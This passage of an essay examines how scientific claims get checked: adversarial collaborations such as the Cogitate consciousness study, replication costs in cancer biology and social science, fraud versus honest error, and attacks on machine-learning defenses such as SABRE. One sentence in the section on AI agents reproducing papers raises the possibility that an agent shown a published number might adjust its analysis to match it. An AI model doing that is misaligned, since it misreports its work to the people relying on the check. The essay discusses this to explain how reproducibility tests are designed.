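The rival researchers first define their disagreement, which can take months because critics often attack a claim that the other side never made. They then look for an experiment in which their views predict different results. They write down the design, the analysis and what each possible outcome would mean, including the outcomes that neither side wants. A neutral researcher, often called the arbiter, settles arguments. Both sides publish one paper together, and each can add its own comments if they still disagree about what the results mean.

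### Early collaborations

One of the first examples came from research on motivation. Miriam Erez had found that people worked harder toward goals they had helped to set, while Gary Latham had found that assigned goals worked just as well. For a 1988 paper, *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, they designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the go-between. Much of the difference came from the instructions, a detail that is easy to miss in a published methods section. Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had given reasons for them. When the goals were explained, assigned goals worked about as well as jointly chosen ones.

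The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". He came up with the approach while resolving a theoretical dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), he and Ralph Hertwig studied a well-known error in reasoning, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading about an outspoken woman called Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people are asked how many of 100 such women fit each description, while Kahneman expected it to persist. They ran three experiments and still disagreed about what the results meant.

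In their paper, they also advised future rivals to let the arbiter control the data and publish with only one side if the other pulls out. They said both sides should expect the first study to be inconclusive and let each other propose a follow-up, since people who dislike a result usually think of a better experiment as soon as they see it.

A later collaboration ended in agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported that it kept rising. With Mellers again as the neutral party, the two sides reanalyzed Killingsworth's data in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness leveled off at an income of about $100,000 among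 the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people and kept rising for everyone else.

The 2010 study had missed this because it asked people whether they had felt certain emotions the day before, and most answered at or near the happy end of the scale. The scale could therefore detect people becoming less miserable, but not happy people becoming happier. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he averaged across everyone.

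This case was easier than most because the two sides disagreed about the shape of one curve, they already had data that could settle the question, and both turned out to be partly right. It departed from the usual procedure because the data existed before the collaboration began. It could not show that money causes happiness, and neither original study had shown this.

### Two theories of consciousness

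The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far is Cogitate, which tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when a network of brain areas broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, is an important part of that network. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a system's ability to influence itself as a single whole. Its supporters expect to find that ability mostly toward the back of the brain, where the connections form dense grids.

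More experiments of the usual kind were unlikely to settle the matter. Quanta Magazine describes a survey by Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, of more than 400 experiments on consciousness. Yaron could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, brought 14 people to a workshop in Seattle. Three researchers who backed neither theory, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, agreed to lead the project. The theorists then spent nine months working out predictions. A third group of theories, championed by Hakwan Lau, dropped out because nobody could find predictions that distinguished them clearly enough from GNWT.

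Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 30 April 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and pressed a button when they saw a particular target. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which shows where blood flow changes but is slow. They recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates brain activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

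The project tried to keep the theorists away from the data. Neutral teams collected and analyzed it. For the two scanning methods, MRI and MEG, they used a third of the usable data to tune their analysis and kept the rest for the test, which left 73 people for MRI and 65 for MEG. The separation was not quite complete. A list of contributions on the project's website, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, names Melanie Boly, a proponent of IIT, as head of one of the sites that recorded from electrodes, although other people collected and analyzed the data.

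### What failed

The theorists had agreed on three main predictions and on what would count as passing or failing.

| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mostly at the back. This held for both the kind of picture and the direction it faced. | In the prefrontal cortex too. This held for the kind of picture, but mostly not for its direction. |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This passed, though the signal for a face's direction faded after half a second. | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears. The second response was missing. |
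| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back stay synchronized throughout. They did so only briefly. | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronizes with areas that recognize the picture. The planned measure did not support this, but an unplanned one did. |

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% with prefrontal electrodes. The program was also tested on the direction of a face, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. It did much better than guessing with data from the back of the brain, but no better than guessing with prefrontal electrode or MRI data. With prefrontal MEG data it reached 35%, but that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

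GNWT failed most clearly in its prediction of a second response. It predicted that prefrontal cortex would show one burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. The same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect it. Many prefrontal electrodes also responded strongly when the picture appeared, so they were working.

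IIT's failure is less certain. Its supporters had predicted lasting synchrony between the early visual areas of the cortex and the areas that recognize faces or objects. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The MEG data did not show lasting synchrony either, though they are less precise about location. The evidence that IIT passed its duration test is also fairly weak. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was visible, and the agreed rules let a theory pass if the pattern appeared for just one feature of the picture.

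Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. They invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How the theorists responded

Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When they get an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it.

The neutral team presented the results in New York in June 2023, on a chart with green marks for successes and red for failures. IIT had slightly more green, and the audience reacted as though it had won. Boly said on stage that the results supported IIT's claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. She said "sampling limitations" might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene emphasized that the prefrontal cortex had responded even to pictures irrelevant to the task. He suggested that there was no second response because participants'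 minds had wandered, so they never consciously registered the picture's disappearance. He also complained to Quanta Magazine that IIT had faced easier tests and that nobody had tested its mathematical core.

Dehaene's explanation had partly appeared in the agreed predictions, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* four months before the New York event. They expected a second response "if this offset is consciously detected", meaning if the participant noticed the picture disappear. The experiment did not ask participants whether they had noticed, so GNWT could be defended against a missing response by saying that they had not. Ferrante and colleagues find this explanation hard to accept, because a picture vanishing from the middle of a screen is an obvious change in what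 a person experiences.

The prediction has since become weaker. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in macaques and mice, in which GNWT's supporters have only a "weak theoretical commitment" to the second response. They also now expect the workspace to keep actively representing a picture for as long as the animal is conscious of it, whereas the 2023 protocol allowed activity to return to its normal level while the information remained in a silent form. Changing a theory after a failed prediction is reasonable if the new version can fail too. The follow-up sets criteria in advance and will test whether disrupting the prefrontal cortex changes what the rest of the brain represents, which Cogitate could not do.

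### The open letter

The project also led to a dispute with people outside it. *Nature* asked Lau, whose own theories were no longer part of the comparison, to review the paper. He wrote a negative report in July 2023 and posted it online in August, as Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times*. He thought the researchers had not specified carefully enough where in the brain they would test each prediction, and he doubted that the project meaningfully tested the theories.

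Lau then helped write an open letter, posted in September 2023 and signed by 124 experts, which called IIT pseudoscience. The letter argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims. Critics also objected that the theory could imply that plants are slightly conscious. The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, where Tononi and his colleagues wrote that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". According to Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from*, Koch believes the Cogitate results prompted the letter, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees and blames wider frustration with a field in which everyone has a theory.

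Lau had a competing theory to defend, but his complaint about the test has merit. Seth, who thinks the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted, agrees in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that the predictions tested ideas about where in the brain each theory applies, not either theory's core. Other theories share some of those ideas, so a successful prediction about the back of the brain doesn't specifically support IIT, and a failed prediction about the front also counts against some theories related to GNWT. Seth thinks the theories couldn't have been compared without accepting this limitation.

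None of this makes IIT pseudoscience, because its supporters made a testable prediction about synchrony, and the prediction failed. It is harder to say how much that failure should count against the theory, since nobody can yet apply its mathematics to a whole brain.

### Both can learn and still disagree

Suppose two rivals agree that an experiment has an 80% chance of producing a certain result if a theory is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the odds that each should put on the theory, H, after seeing the result, D:

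$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is 0.8/0.2, so both rivals should multiply their odds by four. A believer who was 90% sure of the theory goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 36 to 1, or about 97%. A skeptic who gave it a 10% chance goes from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Both have correctly become more confident in the theory, but the believer still thinks it is almost certainly true and the skeptic still thinks it is probably false. The skeptic would need four independent results like this, counting this one, to become more than 90% sure.

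So lasting disagreement doesn't prove stubbornness. Changing the agreed probabilities after seeing the result is more suspicious. Suppose the predicted result fails to appear. The agreed chance of this was 20% if the theory was true and 80% if it was false, so the believer's confidence in the theory should fall from 90% to 69%. If the believer now raises the 20% figure to 60% because electrode coverage was poor, confidence falls only to 87%. That revision may be correct, since 12 electrodes are very few. But the believer knew beforehand that coverage might be poor, and could have raised the figure then.

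Cogitate's written criteria defined passing and failing, but included no numbers like these to show how much each failure should reduce anyone's confidence. Ferrante and colleagues themselves say the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results of different importance and reliability.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Cory Clark, Thomas Costello, Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock argue for adversarial collaboration in *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2022). Researchers working alone can test a weak version of their opponents' view, or keep their own view so vague that no result counts against it. Working with an opponent makes both harder. The method can also shorten disputes in which each side publishes study after study and dismisses the other's.

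The cases above support part of this argument. Erez and Latham found a difference in their methods, and the income researchers found a flaw in an old questionnaire. Cogitate made theorists commit to predictions they had never made before, and its data are now public. But it doesn't seem to have eliminated any theories. Lau told Zimmer that recent discussions had not given him the impression that the results had affected the theories. Seth thinks the most anyone can hope for from such a project is that other people change their minds, as Kahneman also believed. That is plausible, because onlookers have less to lose, but testing it would require surveying them before and after the results.

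There is also little evidence on how often these projects finish. Rivals who fall out while planning an experiment may never publish anything about it, so the published cases probably make the method look more reliable than it is. Successful projects can also be very slow. Cogitate's first experiment involved 42 scientists and took seven years from the first workshop to publication, partly because of the pandemic. In 2023 the team expected results from its second experiment in 2024, but it was still analyzing them in spring 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*. Templeton committed $20 million to its whole series of consciousness collaborations, of which Gibbons and colleagues count five. Brain scanning is expensive, though, and a collaboration can cost far less when the data already exist, as in the income study.

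The method also needs opponents who are willing to risk a public failure and whose views predict different results, so it may work best for disputes that were already fairly civil and precise. Attackers and defenders in adversarial robustness, for example, rarely work together like this. Adversarial collaboration also does little to check the existing literature, because a joint experiment usually produces new data. If Ariely had designed a new deadlines experiment with Hyndman and Bisin, it might have shown that deadlines don't improve proofreading, but it wouldn't have revealed that the old spreadsheet was full of altered numbers.

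## What does it cost to check a result, and who can get the materials?

A sleuth can do a GRIM test with a pocket calculator, whereas the Cogitate project needed 42 scientists and seven years. Most of the difference comes from what the critic has to obtain. A critic who needs only the published paper can start at once, but one who needs the original data usually has to ask the people whose work is in doubt, and one who needs new data has to pay for it.

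The fullest account of what it takes to check a laboratory result comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which tried between 2013 and 2020 to repeat experiments from influential cancer papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), by the project's organizers Errington, Denis and colleagues, describes the obstacles they met. The table compares the project with cases from the other kinds of check.

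| Kind of check | A documented case | What the critic needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic check | One person looked through the figures of 20,621 papers | The paper, and sometimes the raw data | Authors who keep the data private |
| Breaking a defense | About two million evaluations of the k-WTA classifier per picture | Code, a trained model and experience with attacks | Authors who don't release the model |
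| Reanalysis | 13 working days per paper, on average, for the Institute for Replication's teams | Data, preferably code, and knowledge of the field | Authors, or the owners of confidential data |
| New study with people | 124 paid participants for the new deadlines experiment | Participants and the original instructions | An ethics committee |
| Laboratory replication | 197 weeks per paper, on average | Cells, animals, equipment and practical skill | The original laboratory, its lawyers or an ethics committee |
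| Adversarial collaboration | Seven years for Cogitate's first experiment | A willing opponent and usually new data | Either side |

### A classifier and a cancer experiment

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually exact costs for attacking defenses, because language models did the work. Each model got a defense's code and 1,000 pictures to alter, by at most 8/255 per pixel for color pictures. It had to get the classifier running, obtain a usable gradient, try a single step along it, and then build an attack with many steps. It had one GPU, the kind of chip used for most machine learning calculations. The language model itself cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

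The computing took 24 to 56 hours, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that was for each defense or for all 75 in the collection. If it was for each defense, and a GPU rents for $1 an hour (my assumption), one attempt costs at most about $60. The most successful model broke 11 of 51 real defenses, so each success would cost about $280. A human expert's salary would add much more. Some attacks also need far more computing, such as the one on k-WTA, which would take two billion evaluations for 1,000 pictures.

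By comparison, the cancer project spent about $53,000 per experiment. An average paper took 197 weeks, including 90 weeks of laboratory work.

Mistakes are also much easier to fix on a computer. If an attack fails, the critic can change a line of code and run it again the same night. In one of the cancer experiments, the team injected mice with tumor cells whose glow was supposed to show when the disease had reached the right stage to start a drug. The mice became ill but no glow appeared, so the team could not start the drug on schedule. They had to select brighter cells, run a pilot study to work out the timing, and begin again with new mice.

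### Why only 50 of 193 experiments were finished

The cancer project chose 193 experiments from 53 papers published between 2010 and 2012. Reviewers had to approve a detailed plan for each experiment before work began.

| Stage | Experiments left |
|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 |
| Kept after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Submitted to reviewers as detailed plans | 97 |
| Plans accepted | 87 |
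| Started in a laboratory | 76 |
| Completed | 50, from 23 papers |

The biggest loss came before any lab work began. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough to repeat it without asking the authors for clarification. Some left out only catalog numbers and a few settings, while others didn't state how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never answered. The amount of work requested doesn't explain much of this, because authors who were asked more questions were only slightly less helpful.

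For 136 experiments, the team also needed cells, antibodies, animals or pieces of DNA that no company or public repository supplied. The original researchers agreed to share them for 94 of these experiments, but the materials didn't always arrive. In one case, the two institutions spent more than a year on the legal paperwork for a plasmid, a ring of DNA, and the team finally made its own.

The team also wanted the original data, mainly to work out how many animals or samples a fair test would need. Data were public for only four experiments. Even after writing to the authors, the team had no data for 68% of the experiments, so it sometimes had to estimate results from the height of the bars in a published graph.

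Two-thirds of the experiments that reached a laboratory needed changes to the approved plan, and the team could make all the changes in only 41% of those. For example, one experiment on brain tumors required a gene to be active in at least 80% of the cells. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but it never reached 80% and stopped as the costs rose. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* lists four papers for which laboratories began work but got no experimental outcome.

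Money also limited the project directly, because the organizers dropped some workable experiments early so that they could afford to finish others. The 143 unfinished experiments therefore provide very little evidence about whether the original findings were true. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the finished experiments tested 158 effects, and that the evidence was often weaker than in the original papers or inconsistent with it.

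### Half of the social science results

DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the largest recent effort in the social sciences, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). 865 researchers took part, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, identified 1,500 eligible papers from 2009 to 2018, but teams started replications for only 198 and finished 164. The result was statistically significant and in the original direction for 49.3% of the replicated papers, with a 95% interval from 43.8% to 54.7%.

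That figure depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The median correlation also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the project chose only positive results and chance had inflated some of them. But most of the replications were large enough that they would very probably have detected an effect of the original size.

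The median replication had a sample of 545 participants, compared with 206 for the original studies. Teams could save money by using existing data that the original studies had not used, and they did this for 66 of the 164 papers. Of those, 51% replicated, compared with 48% where teams collected new data. So the cheaper method doesn't seem to give very different results, at least for questions that existing data can answer.

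Available resources also affected which papers got tested. SCORE drew eligible papers at random, but a replication went ahead only if a team had the time, money and expertise for it. Psychology's share rose from about 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed replications, while the shares of education and political science fell. The "one half" therefore describes studies that a team had the resources to repeat. Expensive studies might replicate more often, because the researchers had more to lose from a mistake, or less often, because nobody is likely to check them.

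### Data "available on request"

Many researchers promise to share their data on request. Errington and colleagues consider such policies ineffective, partly because requests tend to arrive long after the researchers have moved on to other work, when the data may be hard to recover even for an author who wants to help. Someone who does get the data may also not share them for years, as happened with the deadlines spreadsheets, which took 17 years to reach Data Colada.

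For SCORE, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) measured how often they could get the data behind published papers. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, they took 600 papers from 62 journals, searched for the data online and counted any that authors supplied when asked. In the published version, authors had shared data for only 144 papers (24%). The team could rebuild the data for another 38 from the original sources, such as public surveys.

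They then tested 143 of these data sets. About 54% of the papers reproduced exactly and 74% at least approximately, with numbers within 15% of the published ones (or within 0.05 for p-values). In the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, at least approximate reproduction succeeded for 88% of papers with both data and code, 73% with data alone, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the data. Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. But when rebuilt data lead to a different result, the critic often can't tell whether the author made a mistake or the rebuilt data don't match the original.

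Journal rules probably help, since Miske and colleagues found higher reproducibility in journals that require data sharing. Data were available for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education. Neighboring fields also differed widely, with 51% in economics excluding finance and 10% in finance.

This evidence only compares journals, though. Journals with strict rules may attract authors who would have shared anyway, and some fields have shared data for longer than others. Mandates also don't help when authors have no right to share their data. SCORE counted 11 papers with legally or ethically restricted data, all in economics.

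### When a model is not available

Machine learning results are easy to check only while the model still runs. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers to build a collection of defenses, and found 211 sufficiently different ones with public code. They spent a few hours trying to run each defense and got only 46 to work, or 22%. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and they stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. The cancer project completed a slightly higher share of its planned experiments, 26%, but it had already spent years on them, whereas a few more days of work would probably get many more of the defenses running.

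If the authors release no trained model, the critic has to train one. This is expensive for adversarial training, because a ten-step attack raises the number of gradient calculations per training step from one to roughly 11. The authors can also object that the critic trained the model badly, much as scientists can blame a failed replication on poor technique. Only a few organizations could afford to train a large language model.

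Commercial models usually allow only black-box attacks, and the attacker may have to pay for every answer. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per answer, an attack that needs as many answers as the one on k-WTA would cost $2,000 per picture, or $2 million for 1,000 pictures. The company could also close the attacker's account long before the attack finished. Preparing the images on public models is cheaper, but if those images don't fool the commercial model, the attacker has learned little about how robust it is.

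The owner may also change the model or withdraw it. If the model has changed, a critic who gets a different result can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or the new version behaves differently. Social scientists face the same problem. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a team repeating a 2009 study today, in which Americans were shown material about President Obama, should use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about. Keeping a copy of the old model would solve the problem for machine learning, but only the owner can do that.

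### Can AI agents do the checking?

The language models in *AutoAdvExBench* worked as agents that could write and run code, look at the results and decide what to try next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as clear exercises for students, but did much worse on code from real papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on that code, breaking 11 of 51 defenses, where a break meant cutting accuracy to less than half its normal level.

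The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have. They also never found a way around obfuscated gradients, which mislead attacks, and giving them a published attack on the same defense barely helped. These agents used models from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so 21% is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

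A successful attack on a defense is easy to verify without trusting the agent that made it. Reproducing a social science paper is harder to automate because a mismatch between the agent's results and the paper's may be due to the agent's own error.

In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah (2026) broke the working code of five studies in controlled ways and asked language models to repair it. A repair counted only if the output matched the correct results. Agents could meaningfully reduce the manual work. *PaperRepro* (2026) divides the job of reproducing results among several agents, partly because earlier agents often ran the original scripts without properly recording the output. It got the best overall result on a standard test of such systems.

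*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing results from 48 papers using the data and a description of the methods, without the code, the results or the papers themselves. The agents largely recovered the published results, although success varied a lot between models and papers. People had already verified that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the failures came from the agents or from vague descriptions. Hiding the results was sensible, because an agent given the published number might adjust its analysis to match it.

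A test that uses only reproducible papers can't show how often an agent would approve an irreproducible one. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) comes closer to real use by comparing agents with people who reanalyzed the same studies. But disagreement doesn't show that the agent was wrong, because the agents had to test the paper's claim as stated, while the people may have chosen a different analysis that they thought was better.

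False alarms could be a serious problem even for a fairly accurate agent. In SCORE, about 12% of papers with both data and code failed to reproduce even approximately. If an agent checked 100 such papers, caught all 12 failures and wrongly failed 15% of the other 88, it would flag 25 papers, 13 of them wrongly. Someone would still have to check all 25 before writing to any authors, although that is much less work than checking 100.

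## Does it matter whether the critic is looking for fraud or for honest error?

A critic who finds a wrong number can report it without knowing how it got there. Herndon and his co-authors could point to the formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet to show that it left out five countries. An accusation of fraud needs much more evidence, because the critic also has to show what somebody did and that they did it knowingly.

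### What an accusation has to prove

The US regulation on research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research (Office of Research Integrity (ORI), 2025). Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research. The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

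Even then, a finding of misconduct requires that the person departed significantly from what other researchers in the field accept, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* lists the definition of recklessness among the points institutions still have to work out.

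The institution has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the charge is true, meaning that it is more likely true than not. This is a lower standard than in a criminal trial, but the institution has to meet it for a particular person. Suppose investigators are certain that one of three people altered a spreadsheet but have no evidence about which one. Each is 33% likely to be responsible, so the investigators can't make a finding against any of them. The data are still false, so a journal has good reason to retract the paper.

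The Department of Health and Human Services revised these rules in September 2024. The revision took effect on 1 January 2025, and institutions must apply it to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. The draft revision defined honest error as "a mistake made in good faith" (quoted in The National Law Review's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*). The department dropped this and several other definitions after commenters complained that they didn't make the rules clearer, according to its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024).

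Misconduct cases are also slow and laborious. An institution has 90 days for a first inquiry, or longer if it gives reasons, and cannot make a finding until it has completed a full investigation. ORI estimates that the final report alone takes 160 hours. The institution doesn't have to tell the person who complained whether an investigation will follow. The rules generally exclude misconduct more than six years old, unless the accused has since reused or cited the suspect material for possible benefit, or public health may be at risk. But institutions may acknowledge at any time that data are unreliable, so they can warn readers before reaching a finding.

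### How many wrong papers are fraudulent?

Most evidence on this question comes from retractions. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, reviewed all 2,047 biomedical and life-science articles that the PubMed database listed as retracted on 3 May 2012. They attributed 67.4% to misconduct and 21.3% to error.

Their definition of misconduct is broader than the federal one. It includes duplicate publication (14.2%), where authors publish the same work twice, while the federal definition excludes self-plagiarism. Another 9.8% were plagiarism, which is misconduct but doesn't make a result false. The remaining 43.4% were fraud or suspected fraud. If we leave out plagiarism and duplication, fraud accounts for about two-thirds of the retractions attributed to either fraud or error.

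Results from other surveys vary widely. A 2006 study by Nath and colleagues, summarized in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, found more than twice as many retractions for unintentional error as for misconduct. *Correcting the literature*, from 2018, found equal numbers for mistakes and fraud. Two newer counts, *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* and *Retractions in Rheumatology*, are closer to the 2012 result.

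| Survey | Retractions examined | Attributed to misconduct | Attributed to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | 395, from 1982 to 2002 | 27.1% | 61.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,047, up to May 2012 | 67.4% | 21.3% |
| *Correcting the literature* | 123 | 26.0% for fraud and 20.3% for plagiarism | 26.0% |
| Latin American institutions | 181 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Rheumatology | 381 | 75.3% | 14.9% |

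Some of the disagreement comes from the retraction notices. Casadevall told Science News (*Misconduct prompts most retractions*) that notices often give no reason or obscure the real one, so a survey that relies on them will miss some fraud. The surveys also define misconduct differently. Only 25 of the 181 Latin American retractions involved fabrication or falsification, and the rheumatology figure includes fake peer review and disputes over authorship.

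Even a perfect survey of retractions would probably overstate how often wrong papers are fraudulent, because journals are more likely to retract a paper for fraud than for honest error. Let f be the share of wrong papers that are fraudulent, and let r_F and r_E be the chances that a journal retracts a fraudulent paper and an honestly mistaken one. The share of fraud among these retractions is

$$\frac{f\,r_F}{f\,r_F + (1-f)\,r_E}$$

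Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wrong papers are fraudulent and the rest contain honest errors. If journals retract 20% of the fraudulent papers and 1% of the others, they will retract 20 fraudulent papers and nine honest ones. Fraud then accounts for 69% of the retractions but 10% of the wrong papers.

Those numbers are invented, but the difference in retraction rates is probably real. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* notes that journals usually correct minor errors instead of retracting the paper. The editor who retracted the deadlines paper said a failed replication alone would not have justified retraction. Sleuths and journals may also examine everything else an author has published if they suspect fraud, but they rarely do so after an honest mistake.

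Studies that look for errors directly also suggest that honest mistakes are common. The Institute for Replication's teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies they checked, while only about 2% of scientists admit to misconduct in anonymous surveys. The figures are not strictly comparable, because many coding errors are harmless and some people won't confess even anonymously.

Journals also fail to retract many fraudulent papers. The Australian researcher Adrian Barnett and his colleagues used a language model to compare 2.6 million cancer papers with retracted papers suspected of coming from paper mills. The model flagged more than 250,000 as similar, according to ČT24's *Výzkum analyzoval 2,6 milionu studií o rakovině, každá desátá byla podvodná*. It recognized 91% of known fraudulent papers in tests, but a resemblance doesn't prove that a paper is fake. If most of the flagged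 papers are fake, fraud may be much more common in cancer research than the surveys of scientists suggest.

### SABRE's four versions

People who break machine learning defenses can usually ignore intent. When Tramèr and colleagues broke k-WTA, for example, their measurements and the original ones could both be correct, because the original tests used weaker attacks. A critic can therefore accept that the defense's designers ran the tests they reported, and show that a better attack succeeds, without accusing anyone.

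SABRE is a harder case because its authors kept changing the code. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) puts a filter in front of a classifier to remove an attacker's changes to a picture. The original test computed the gradient as if the filter left the picture unchanged. This shortcut is standard for filters that have no gradient, but SABRE's filter had one, so the test discarded useful information. After Carlini removed the shortcut, Diallo and Patras agreed that his attack worked and revised the defense.

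| Version | What the authors changed | How Carlini broke it | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | Used the filter's own gradient | 0% |
| Second | Added a step that rounded pixel values | Replaced the rounding step's faulty gradient with an approximation | 0%, on a model that Carlini trained |
| Third (late May 2024) | Rounded values to eight levels inside the filter | Skipped the rounding during the search and restored it for the final test | 0%, on the authors' own model |
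| Fourth (4 June 2024) | Removed all the rounding | Moved against the gradient instead of along it | 4% |

The second version had a new bug. The authors had written their own rounding function so that attackers would still have a gradient to follow, but the gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. An attack that followed it moved away from adversarial examples.

The authors' explanations also changed. They first told Carlini that rounding had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out of the paper because it was unimportant. They later said that the fourth version, which had no rounding, matched the original experiments. Carlini points out that the two statements cannot both be true. When he ran the fourth version with the ordinary attack, it was 100% accurate, but the paper had reported 93%, so he concluded that this code had not produced the published results.

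Carlini doesn't allege misconduct, and these contradictions don't establish it, since researchers can lose track of which version of their code they used. He also didn't need to know the cause, because his attacks worked on every version the authors gave him. The attacks showed that those versions weren't robust, but not what the authors ran for the paper.

Carlini sent the authors an advance copy of his criticisms of their evaluation and printed their reply in full. They replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that designing a new attack against SABRE was outside the scope of their paper. They said they had used the substitute gradient so that attacks could run regardless of the details of the code. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to the filter, which acts more strongly on noisier inputs.

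They also accepted the theoretical argument against the 93% accuracy they had reported for very large pixel changes, but said that no attack method is guaranteed to find the necessary changes. This is a weak defense of the figure, because turning a picture gray doesn't require a search. But it fits an innocent explanation, that they mistook the accuracy they measured under their own attacks for the worst case.

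### Is it easier to criticize without accusing?

Authors can admit a bug without admitting dishonesty. When Tramèr and colleagues broke machine learning defenses, nearly all the researchers who had proposed them accepted the result. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted their spreadsheet error at once but fought the charge that they had selectively excluded data, which implied something about their motives. The spreadsheet error was also much easier to prove, though, so the contrast doesn't show that the implied accusation caused their resistance.

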